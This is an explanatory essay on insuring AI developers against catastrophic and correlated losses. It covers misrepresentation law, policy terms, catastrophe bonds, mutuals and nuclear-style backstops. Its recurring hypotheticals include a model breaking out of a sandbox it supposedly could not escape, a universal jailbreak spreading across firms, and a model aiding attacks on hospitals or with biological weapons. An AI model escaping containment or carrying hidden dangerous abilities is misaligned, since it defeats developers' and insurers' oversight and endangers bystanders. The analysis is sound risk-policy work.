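Insurance can make people careless, but it doesn't always. Trout cites strong evidence of moral hazard among insured drivers, but also an American study of drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and became 30 per cent safer. Cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to increase harm, while cover for rare, severe pollution, such as oil spills, seems to reduce it.

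One likely reason is that insurers put more effort into policies that could cost them a lot. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. A's $500 million policy would exceed that threshold, though its insurer would have a harder job than an oil rig's insurer, who can inspect the rig.

After a disaster, a developer would also bear losses that its policy doesn't cover, including any damage above the limit and perhaps the loss of customers and investors. But reputation protects people best when harm is frequent and falls on a company's own customers, who can go elsewhere. Trout argues that work to prevent catastrophes doesn't reliably give a developer an advantage over its competitors, because such events are rare and highly uncertain. Insurance might even weaken the effect of reputation because,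 according to the memo, a company could advertise its policy as proof that its product is safe.

The harm insurance can do therefore depends on how careful the developer would have been without it. If a developer already ignores the risk of a rare catastrophe, insurance can't make it much more careless, and an insurer that demands better tests might make it more careful.

### A firm that could never pay

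Some developers have a financial reason to ignore the largest catastrophes. Suppose a firm has assets of $5 billion and a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the firm can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $50 million. It could halve the chance of the catastrophe for $80 million. That would prevent $250 million of expected harm but save the firm only $25 million, so it has no financial reason to do it. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof, because it can't pay what a court would order.

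Insurance could improve this firm's incentives. If the firm had a $20 billion policy and the insurer priced the risk accurately, halving the chance of the catastrophe would lower the premium by at least $100 million, more than the precaution costs. But the policy would cost over $200 million a year, and the firm's own expected loss is only $50 million, so it would not buy the policy unless required to.

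Trout asked which AI companies could have survived a $20 billion liability in 2025, a figure chosen because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Several startups probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from investors. Trout concluded that competition distorts developers' incentives more than an inability to pay does. That may be right for a $20 billion loss, but AI could cause more harm than insurers could cover. Trout and colleagues put American losses from the Covid pandemic at roughly $20 trillion, and no AI company could pay for a disaster of that size.

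A firm's wealth doesn't give it more reason to prevent a harm if the law doesn't hold it responsible for that harm. In *Liability and Insurance Comments*, written for a California working group on AI policy, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that developers who don't expect to be liable for a harm have no reason to insure against it and too little reason to prevent it. Requiring them to buy insurance wouldn't solve this, because insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay, and they would expect to pay nothing for that harm.

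### Terms that keep the developer careful

An insurer can write terms into the policy to limit these problems:

| Term | What it helps with | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Deductible: the developer pays the first part of any loss | Weak tests and neglected safeguards | Leaves small losses uninsured and may make the developer slow to report them |
| Shared losses: the developer pays a fixed percentage of every loss | Weak tests, neglected safeguards and risky changes | Gives the developer less cover, and does nothing if it can't pay its share |
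| Notice of material changes | New tools and further training | Creates paperwork and arguments about which changes are material |
| Retesting after updates | New tools, further training and new versions | Adds testing fees and slows releases |
| Cover that ends when the model version changes | New versions that nobody has tested | Leaves gaps in cover and gives the developer a reason to delay security fixes |

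Deductibles and shared losses have to be large to affect decisions about catastrophic risks. A $5 million deductible leaves A with only 1 per cent of a $500 million loss. If A had to pay 20 per cent of every loss, the new tools would raise its own expected loss by $2 million but earn it $5 million, so A would add them. A would decide against the tools only if its share exceeded 50 per cent, and the policy would then cover less than half of the loss.

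Retesting is more direct but can be expensive. If each test costs $2 million and A updates its model every month, A would spend $24 million a year on tests, as much as its premium. An insurer might therefore require a full test only when A changes the weights or adds a tool from an agreed list.

Ending cover when the version changes gives the insurer the most protection, but it can be unfair to a company that rents the model. A hospital could lose its cover overnight because its supplier updated the model without warning. A policy could allow 30 days to test the new version, though the insurer would be covering an untested model in the meantime.

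None of these terms would make A reveal a near miss that happened before it applied for cover. To learn of one, the insurer has to ask for every test result and rely on the law to penalise a false answer.

### Travelers and the firewall

One of the first court cases about a false answer on security concerned a safeguard, multi-factor authentication. International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, bought a cyber policy from Travelers that began in April 2022. On the application, ICS had answered yes when asked whether it required multi-factor authentication "for administrative or privileged access", according to Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*. Attackers hit ICS with ransomware in May. Travelers investigated and said it found that ICS had used multi-factor authentication only for its firewall, not its servers, according to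 Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022).

In July, Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy, or cancel it from the start, saying it would not have sold the policy if it had known the truth. Travelers knew that ICS had suffered a ransomware attack in 2020, in which hackers used an administrator's username and password. But it apparently discovered the problem with the servers only when it investigated the new attack.

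In August, Travelers and ICS agreed to treat the policy as void from the beginning, with no cover for any past, present or future claim, Insurance Journal (2022) reported. The court therefore never decided whether ICS's answer was false. Taft, a law firm, had thought Travelers might struggle to win, because the question did not mention servers and ICS did use multi-factor authentication for something.

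A developer that says its model "cannot carry out cyberattacks" could end up in a similar argument, and the insurer would have the most reason to examine that vague wording after a large loss.

### Honest mistakes in Illinois and the UK

American insurance law differs from state to state. Illinois, where ICS is based, lets an insurer cancel a policy over a false statement in the written application if the applicant meant to deceive or if the statement materially affected the risk, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Misrepresentations and false warranties*. A company can therefore lose all its cover over an honest but material mistake.

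A federal appeals court applied this rule in 2023 in *Meier v. Pacific Life Insurance Co*. Ron Meier applied for life insurance in July 2018 and learned 11 days later that he had terminal lung cancer. He and his wife told the salesman but not the insurer, which delivered the policy in September. After he died, the insurer cancelled the policy and returned the premiums. The court upheld the cancellation because Meier's application had required him to report changes in his health in writing, and the salesman did not represent the insurer. Suppose a developer applied for cover under a similar term, and its model then succeeded at a dangerous task. The developer would have to tell the insurer before the policy was delivered, and telling only its broker might not be enough.

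Illinois insurers can't cancel a policy over every mistake a customer makes. Traub Lieberman, a law firm, describes a case in which a driver hadn't mentioned a second car. The insurer would have charged 35 per cent more if it had known, but the court said the higher price alone did not justify cancelling the policy, because the insurer had no evidence that the risk was higher.

Under the UK's *Insurance Act 2015*, a business must give the insurer a fair presentation of the risk. Its statements of fact must be substantially correct, but its statements of expectation or belief need only be made in good faith. The sample inability claim given earlier contains both a description of a test and a forecast. The developer would have to get the facts about the test right. But if it honestly believed the forecast and had disclosed what it knew, the insurer would probably have to pay even if the forecast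 proved wrong.

A business must also disclose material facts that its senior managers or insurance staff know, or that a reasonable search would reveal. These could include a near miss recorded in an engineer's notes, or a danger that a manager suspected but deliberately avoided confirming. But the duty is to search information that already exists, so it doesn't appear to require new tests. A developer that tested badly and suspected nothing might therefore have little to disclose.

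If a business breaks these rules deliberately or recklessly, the insurer can refuse all claims and keep the premium, though it must prove that the breach was deliberate or reckless. For other breaches, a schedule to the Act, *Insurers' remedies for qualifying breaches*, bases the remedy on what the insurer would have done if it had known the truth. If it would have refused the business, it can cancel the policy but must return the premium. If it would have added a limit or an exclusion, the policy is read as though it contained one. If it would have charged more, it can reduce the payment:

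> Share of the claim paid = premium charged / premium the insurer would have charged

Suppose A wrongly states that all its tests ran properly, not knowing that a broken tool made half of them worthless. The insurer charges $24 million, but if it had known, it would have given no credit for the tests and charged $80 million. Because A paid only 30 per cent of that higher premium, the insurer would have to pay 30 per cent of a $500 million loss, or $150 million. In Illinois, the same honest mistake could mean that A gets only its premium back.

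The British rule seems better suited to inability claims, because even careful testers will sometimes make mistakes. It also gives developers a reason to check their facts, since an error can cost them most of an insurance payout. But insurers can write stricter terms if they make those terms clear to the customer. Courts have also had few chances to interpret the Act, because only a small number of cases have come before them since it took effect in August 2016, according to Mishcon de Reya's *The Insurance Act 2015 10 years on*.

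### When the condition fails with the claim

An insurer might try to avoid these arguments by making inability a condition of cover, but A would then have spent $24 million on a policy that could never pay for this kind of loss. If A's model lacks the ability, it will never cause such a loss. If it has the ability, A has broken the condition and the insurer won't pay.

A condition about safeguards doesn't have this flaw. If A kept its filter running as promised and an attacker still got past it, the policy would pay. Under the UK Act, breaking such a promise usually only suspends cover. If A switched the filter off for a week, it would have no cover for losses resulting from that week, but cover would resume once the filter was back on. A couldn't restore cover this way if it had promised that the model lacked an ability and the model had it all along.

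The insurer could instead name the unexpected ability as the event it insures. An invented clause might read:

> The insurer will pay for losses caused by version 4.1 performing a task that the attached test report found it could not perform. The developer must have carried out the tests as described and given the insurer all its results.

A now has to promise only what it can control, which is to run the tests properly and report them honestly. The insurer bears the 2 per cent chance that the tests missed something. Munich Re's performance cover is similar, but it pays when a model does worse than its provider promised, whereas this cover would pay when a model turned out to be more capable than its developer had claimed.

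Such a clause would not protect a developer that lied, because insurers don't normally cover deliberate wrongdoing. Leung and colleagues put deliberately false claims about AI outside ordinary insurance for this reason. The clause also would not remove the temptation to test weakly, so the insurer would still have to judge the tests and leave A with part of the loss.

After a loss, the insurer might also argue that A knew about the ability, or at least suspected it. A could protect itself by giving the insurer a dated log of every test, including near misses, before the policy began. But people suing A would want to see that log too.

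## What if the claim is wrong for every policyholder at once?

An insurer that agrees to pay for losses caused by a model's unexpected abilities should expect the insurance claims to arrive together. Every copy of a model version has the same weights, so if one copy has an ability that its developer said it lacked, they all do.

Suppose 1,000 firms run agents on the same model, each inside a sandbox, and the developer claims that the model lacks the skill to break out. One insurer covers each firm for a $1 million loss and puts the chance of that loss at 2 per cent a year. It expects to pay $20 million a year whether the losses are independent or not, but the range of possible outcomes is very different:

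| | 1,000 firms | 10,000 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total loss | $20 million | $200 million |
| Standard deviation if losses are independent | $4.4 million | $14 million |
| Standard deviation if one false claim causes them all | $140 million | $1.4 billion |
| Loss if that claim is false (2 per cent chance) | $1 billion | $10 billion |

Selling ten times as many policies cuts the standard deviation from 22 to 7 per cent of the expected loss if the losses are independent. If they share a cause, it stays at 700 per cent, and the insurer's loss in its worst year is ten times larger.

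A shared cause raises the price because the insurer must hold more capital. With 1,000 independent firms, total losses would almost never exceed $35 million, so the insurer needs about $15 million beyond what it expects to pay. If capital costs 5 per cent a year, that adds $750 to each firm's $20,000 share of the expected loss. If one cause could hit every firm at once, the insurer needs $980 million beyond what it expects to pay, which adds $49,000 per firm.

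A false claim wouldn't necessarily harm every firm, since attackers might reach only some of them before anyone noticed. But a small shared risk can still add more to the variation in losses than a large independent one. If 1.9 of the 2 percentage points come from separate accidents and 0.1 from a false claim that hits everyone, the standard deviation is still about $31 million. The insurer could track the separate accidents for decades without learning anything about the shared risk.

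### Why insurers may not share the risk

An insurer can pass part of a large risk to other insurers, but those insurers may not want it. *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2009) models a market in which insurers together have enough capital to share catastrophic risks fully, yet may choose not to sell cover or join in reinsurance. This can happen when extreme losses are relatively likely and each insurer can lose no more than its own capital.

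A simplified, invented example shows how a little sharing can be worse than none. An insurer has $160 million of capital, and there are several unrelated catastrophes, each with a 2 per cent chance each year of costing $1 billion. If the insurer takes on the whole of one, it has a 2 per cent chance of ruin. If it takes on half of each of two, the chance rises to about 4 per cent, because half of either loss would ruin it. If it takes on a tenth of each of ten, it would be ruined only if at least two happened in the same year, and the chance falls to 1.6 per cent. With a twentieth of each of twenty, the chance is below 0.1 per cent. Sharing therefore reduces the risk of ruin only if many insurers do it, and each may wait for the others. Ibragimov and colleagues see a possible role for a central agency in coordinating them.

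Customers can also keep the market from forming. If they know that everyone will claim at once, they have reason to doubt that an insurer that charges low premiums could pay. *Catastrophe insurance equilibrium with correlated claims* (2015) shows that demand can then rise with the price when prices are low, and that the market can fail and not recover.

Sharing risk works in the example because the twenty catastrophes are unrelated. An insurer could combine the risk of a false claim about an AI model with earthquake and hurricane risks, but it would struggle to find twenty unrelated AI models.

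### Dependence on a few providers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80 per cent of the market for models that businesses build into their own software, according to Trout and colleagues. CSIS quotes Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon as saying that insurers cannot afford a provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

The 80 per cent figure overstates how many firms one false claim would affect, because each provider sells several models and the claim may concern only one version. Most firms that build applications also keep a backup model from another provider, but this mainly protects them against outages. The backup can't undo harm the first model has already done, and it may have the same unexpected ability. Developers test their models in similar ways, so a method that missed an ability in one model could easily have missed it in a rival's.

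Trout and colleagues think accumulation from AI is low for now, or manageable through exclusions, because most firms use AI for narrow purposes. They expect this to change quickly, but say nobody systematically tracks how many agents depend on each provider, so insurers have no good way to tell when it has.

### Can a quick repair limit the damage?

A flaw in a shared safeguard can expose every user too, but the developer can often fix it quickly. Researchers found a weakness that could leak customer data from every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. Trout and colleagues say that security researchers found most of the known flaws of this kind before anyone exploited them at scale. They think rapid patching is an underrated protection because a flaw has less time to cause losses when developers rebuild much of their software every few months.

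How much a repair saves depends on how fast the losses occur. Suppose an attacker with a universal jailbreak can hit 20 of the 1,000 firms a day, and each firm hit loses $1 million. A repair after two days would limit the total loss to $40 million. If the attack runs automatically and hits 200 firms an hour, all 1,000 will have been hit within five hours, and the same repair would save nothing.

If a claim that a model cannot do something turns out to be false, the fastest fix is usually to withdraw the model. That would stop attacks through the developer's servers, but it would also cut off every customer at once, and insurers could then face a second wave of insurance claims for lost business.

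### NotPetya and CrowdStrike

Cyber insurers have already dealt with large losses from a single cause. In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. Insured losses were about $3 billion, according to Trout.

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The analytics firm Parametrix estimated that this cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Estimates of insured losses worldwide ranged from $400 million to $1.5 billion. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under 90 minutes, but by then the computers had crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

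Trout argues that insurers had priced such events fairly well. In 2017 American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 per cent of their premiums in claims, less than in earlier years, and early reports after the CrowdStrike failure showed no substantial rise in prices. But the 2017 figure leaves out much of the loss from NotPetya. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies, which don't count as cyber insurance. Its insurers had covered a huge cyberattack without pricing for that risk.

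Those insurers refused to pay, arguing that a standard exclusion for acts of war applied. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023, and the case settled in January 2024, the day before the state's supreme court was due to hear it. Insurers had begun changing their policies well before then. According to CSIS, Lloyd's told its syndicates in July 2019 to state whether each policy covered or excluded cyber losses, and phased in the rule from January 2020. Cyber insurers also added exclusions for attacks by states and failures of critical infrastructure, and set lower limits for catastrophes. Most AI cover is still silent, as Merck's cyber cover was, meaning that the policy neither expressly covers nor excludes the losses.

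### Customers and bystanders

In the sandbox example, the victims are the model's own customers, so an insurer could estimate its exposure by asking policyholders which model they use. This doesn't work if the ability lets people attack outsiders. If a model turns out to be able to break into hospital networks, a cyber insurer could face claims from hundreds of hospitals that have never bought any AI.

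A claim can be wrong for every policyholder at once without any malfunction. Trout and colleagues point out that a new model can change everyone's risk simply by being more capable. With the help of Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes for its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025. An attacker with the same model could have looked for the same flaws.

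Harm to outsiders can also far exceed what private insurers could cover. Trout and colleagues think these insurers could manage a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty. Trout cites a 2015 scenario in which a cyberattack on the American power grid cost about $1 trillion over five years. A biological attack could be worse, since Covid cost the United States far more than $1 trillion.

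Even a very large policy would cover only a small part of the victims' losses in such a disaster. Much of the value of insuring against it would have to come from giving someone a reason to check the developer's claim beforehand.

### Excluding or capping the loss

For now, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by a failure of the underlying model. To enforce this exclusion, an insurer must show that the model was at fault, not the firm that built on it. An investigator might run the same prompts on the model alone, then check the firm's instructions, its training data and the documents its system retrieved. Establishing fault is often impossible without detailed logs, so the exclusion may only postpone the uncertainty until someone files a claim.

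If a model breaks out of a sandbox that it was supposedly unable to escape, a court might decide that an exclusion for "model failure" doesn't apply, because the model succeeded at something difficult rather than failing in the usual sense. An insurer that wants to exclude unexpected abilities should name them in the policy.

If the exclusion holds, the insurer no longer has a reason to examine the claim. The 1,000 firms would have a strong reason, but few could test the model properly or persuade the developer to switch off its safeguards for them.

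A cap can preserve some of the insurer's incentive to test the claim. Suppose a $2 million test would detect the sandbox-breaking ability 80 per cent of the time if the model had it, and the insurer could then avoid the loss. With $1 billion at stake and a 2 per cent chance that the claim is false, the test prevents an average of $16 million in losses. If each policy pays at most $200,000 for a loss with a shared cause, the total at stake falls to $200 million and the test prevents an average of $3.2 million, so it is still worth buying. With a cap of $50,000, that average falls to $0.8 million and the test is not worth buying.

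A cap like this needs a definition of a shared cause. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies specify which losses count as linked, such as those caused by errors from the same bad dataset. For an inability claim, the policy could link all losses in which the same version of a model used the same unexpected ability.

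### Selling the risk to investors

Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors to pay for a disaster. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue them. A separate company would hold the investors' money in safe assets, and the developer would pay the investors each year. If a defined catastrophe happened, some or all of the money would go toward the damage, and the investors would lose that money.

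The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2 per cent of the money each year. Investors would want a further four to six times that for taking on a new and poorly understood risk, so the developer would pay 10 to 14 per cent a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million. The proposal suggests the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, which is still small next to a trillion-dollar infrastructure attack.

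Investors might also demand higher returns than these estimates assume. A hurricane has little effect on the stock market, which is one reason investors like hurricane bonds. An AI catastrophe would probably bring down AI companies' shares, so many investors would lose money on their bonds and their shares at the same time.

The bond also needs a trigger that determines when it pays. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event is faster, but someone has to choose the event in advance, which is hard when the danger is an ability nobody expected. A third option is to pay when losses across the industry pass a threshold, though this weakens each developer's incentive to be careful. For an inability claim, the bond could instead pay when an agreed tester gets the model to perform the task, as in the cover suggested earlier for the cost of withdrawing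 a model.

Bondholders would have a reason to examine the claim, since they lose their money if it is false and the bond pays out. But each would own only a small part of the risk, and few could test a frontier model. AI Frontiers proposes linking each developer's payments to an independent index of its safety practices, based on audits. Most investors would probably rely on that index, and the people who compile it would lose nothing if they were wrong.

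AI Frontiers also argues that if nobody bought the bonds, that would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It could equally mean that investors didn't understand the tests. Trout and colleagues are more cautious about the bonds' usefulness, because outsiders know so little about AI developers that somebody would still have to assess the risk before issuing a bond. Catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5 per cent of cyber insurance cover.

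### Making developers insure each other

Trout would require the few frontier developers to carry insurance of perhaps $2 billion or more for named catastrophes. The policies could not exclude biological attacks or failures of critical infrastructure. Trout thinks a broader requirement with limits of around $100 million would do much less good, because insurers would spread their attention over many firms and put little work into the worst risks.

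Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell the larger policies. After talking to people in the industry, Trout expects that some would offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, but that supply would run short much above $500 million. The government could encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as American nuclear operators did. If the developers refused, it could make existing insurers provide the cover through a joint pool.

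Developers could not meet the requirement with a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered using one, according to CSIS. A captive keeps the risk within the same business and has little reason to question what its parent says about a model.

A mutual would give developers a strong reason to examine one another's claims. If five of them shared a $2 billion loss equally, each would pay $400 million, even though only one had made the mistake. Developers also employ many of the people best able to find a hidden ability, and could lend staff to the mutual.

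But competitors may not want each other's engineers to have access to their unreleased models. Five members are also too few to spread the risk well, particularly if they all rely on the same tests. They might also prefer not to raise standards. Trout warns that when courts judge carelessness by what is normal in an industry, a monopoly insurer can reduce claims by keeping the norm low. The stricter liability that Trout favours would remove this option.

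On balance, a mutual looks like a better way than exclusions or bonds to get inability claims tested seriously. It would need its own testers, with guaranteed access to every member's models.

### What AI could borrow from nuclear power

Even a large mutual could run out of money, so several proposals add a government backstop, a public commitment to help pay for losses above a certain level. The American scheme for nuclear accidents is the usual model. Congress created it with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and has extended it to 2065. It has three layers:

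1. Private insurance pays for the first $500 million of damage to the public.
2. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all the country's commercial reactors share the cost, up to a fixed amount per reactor. Trout and colleagues put this layer at about $13 billion, but the maximum rose in 2023 to about $158 million per reactor. With roughly 95 reactors, it now comes to about $15 billion.
3. The government stands behind the other two layers. The Act sets no sum for this, but commits Congress to review the accident and decide what further compensation is needed.

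The second layer gives each owner a financial interest in the safety of the other owners' reactors. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for AI companies to be required to carry liability insurance, as nuclear plant owners are.

CSIS says the scheme would need major changes to fit AI. Reactors are few, their locations are known, and one federal agency supervises them. An accident happens at one site, so it is easy to tell when the scheme should pay. AI models run inside millions of business processes at tens of thousands of organisations, with no common regulator, and a single defect could cause losses at thousands of them.

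These objections are convincing for losses to a model's customers. They are weaker for a developer's liability to outsiders, because there are even fewer frontier developers than reactor operators and the government knows who they are. But the small number is also a problem, because five developers would have to promise $3 billion each to match the nuclear industry's $15 billion.

Deciding when an AI scheme should pay would also be harder. CSIS wants the law to define in advance which kinds of model failure count, how large the losses must be and who certifies the event, so that the scheme doesn't end up in court as Merck's claim did. A definition based on "failure" could miss the same cases as an exclusion for model failure, since a model with an unexpected ability may be working properly.

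CSIS has doubts about the nuclear scheme but would keep its layers, so private and industry money would be used before the government's. It would prepare the government backstop now but delay putting it into effect, partly because Congress has no loss data for setting the amounts. Waiting for data is sensible when losses are frequent, but the first useful data on a catastrophe caused by an unexpected ability might come from the catastrophe itself, so Congress would have to rely on tests and scenarios. After the attacks of 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which halted major construction projects and grounded flights until the government intervened. Congress then had to design a backstop during a crisis.

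A government promise to cover the largest losses with taxpayers' money can weaken the incentive to check a developer's claim. Trout and colleagues describe the terrorism insurance backstop that Congress created in 2002 as a subsidy and cite evidence that it made people less careful. The nuclear scheme avoids some of this problem by making the industry pay first.

As a condition of the backstop, the government could also require developers to give its testers each model with the safeguards off, along with the full record of their own tests. Government testers can use secret information about weapons that private checkers may not see. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments share summary scores from such tests with insurers, so an underwriter could learn whether a model had helped with a biological weapon without learning how.
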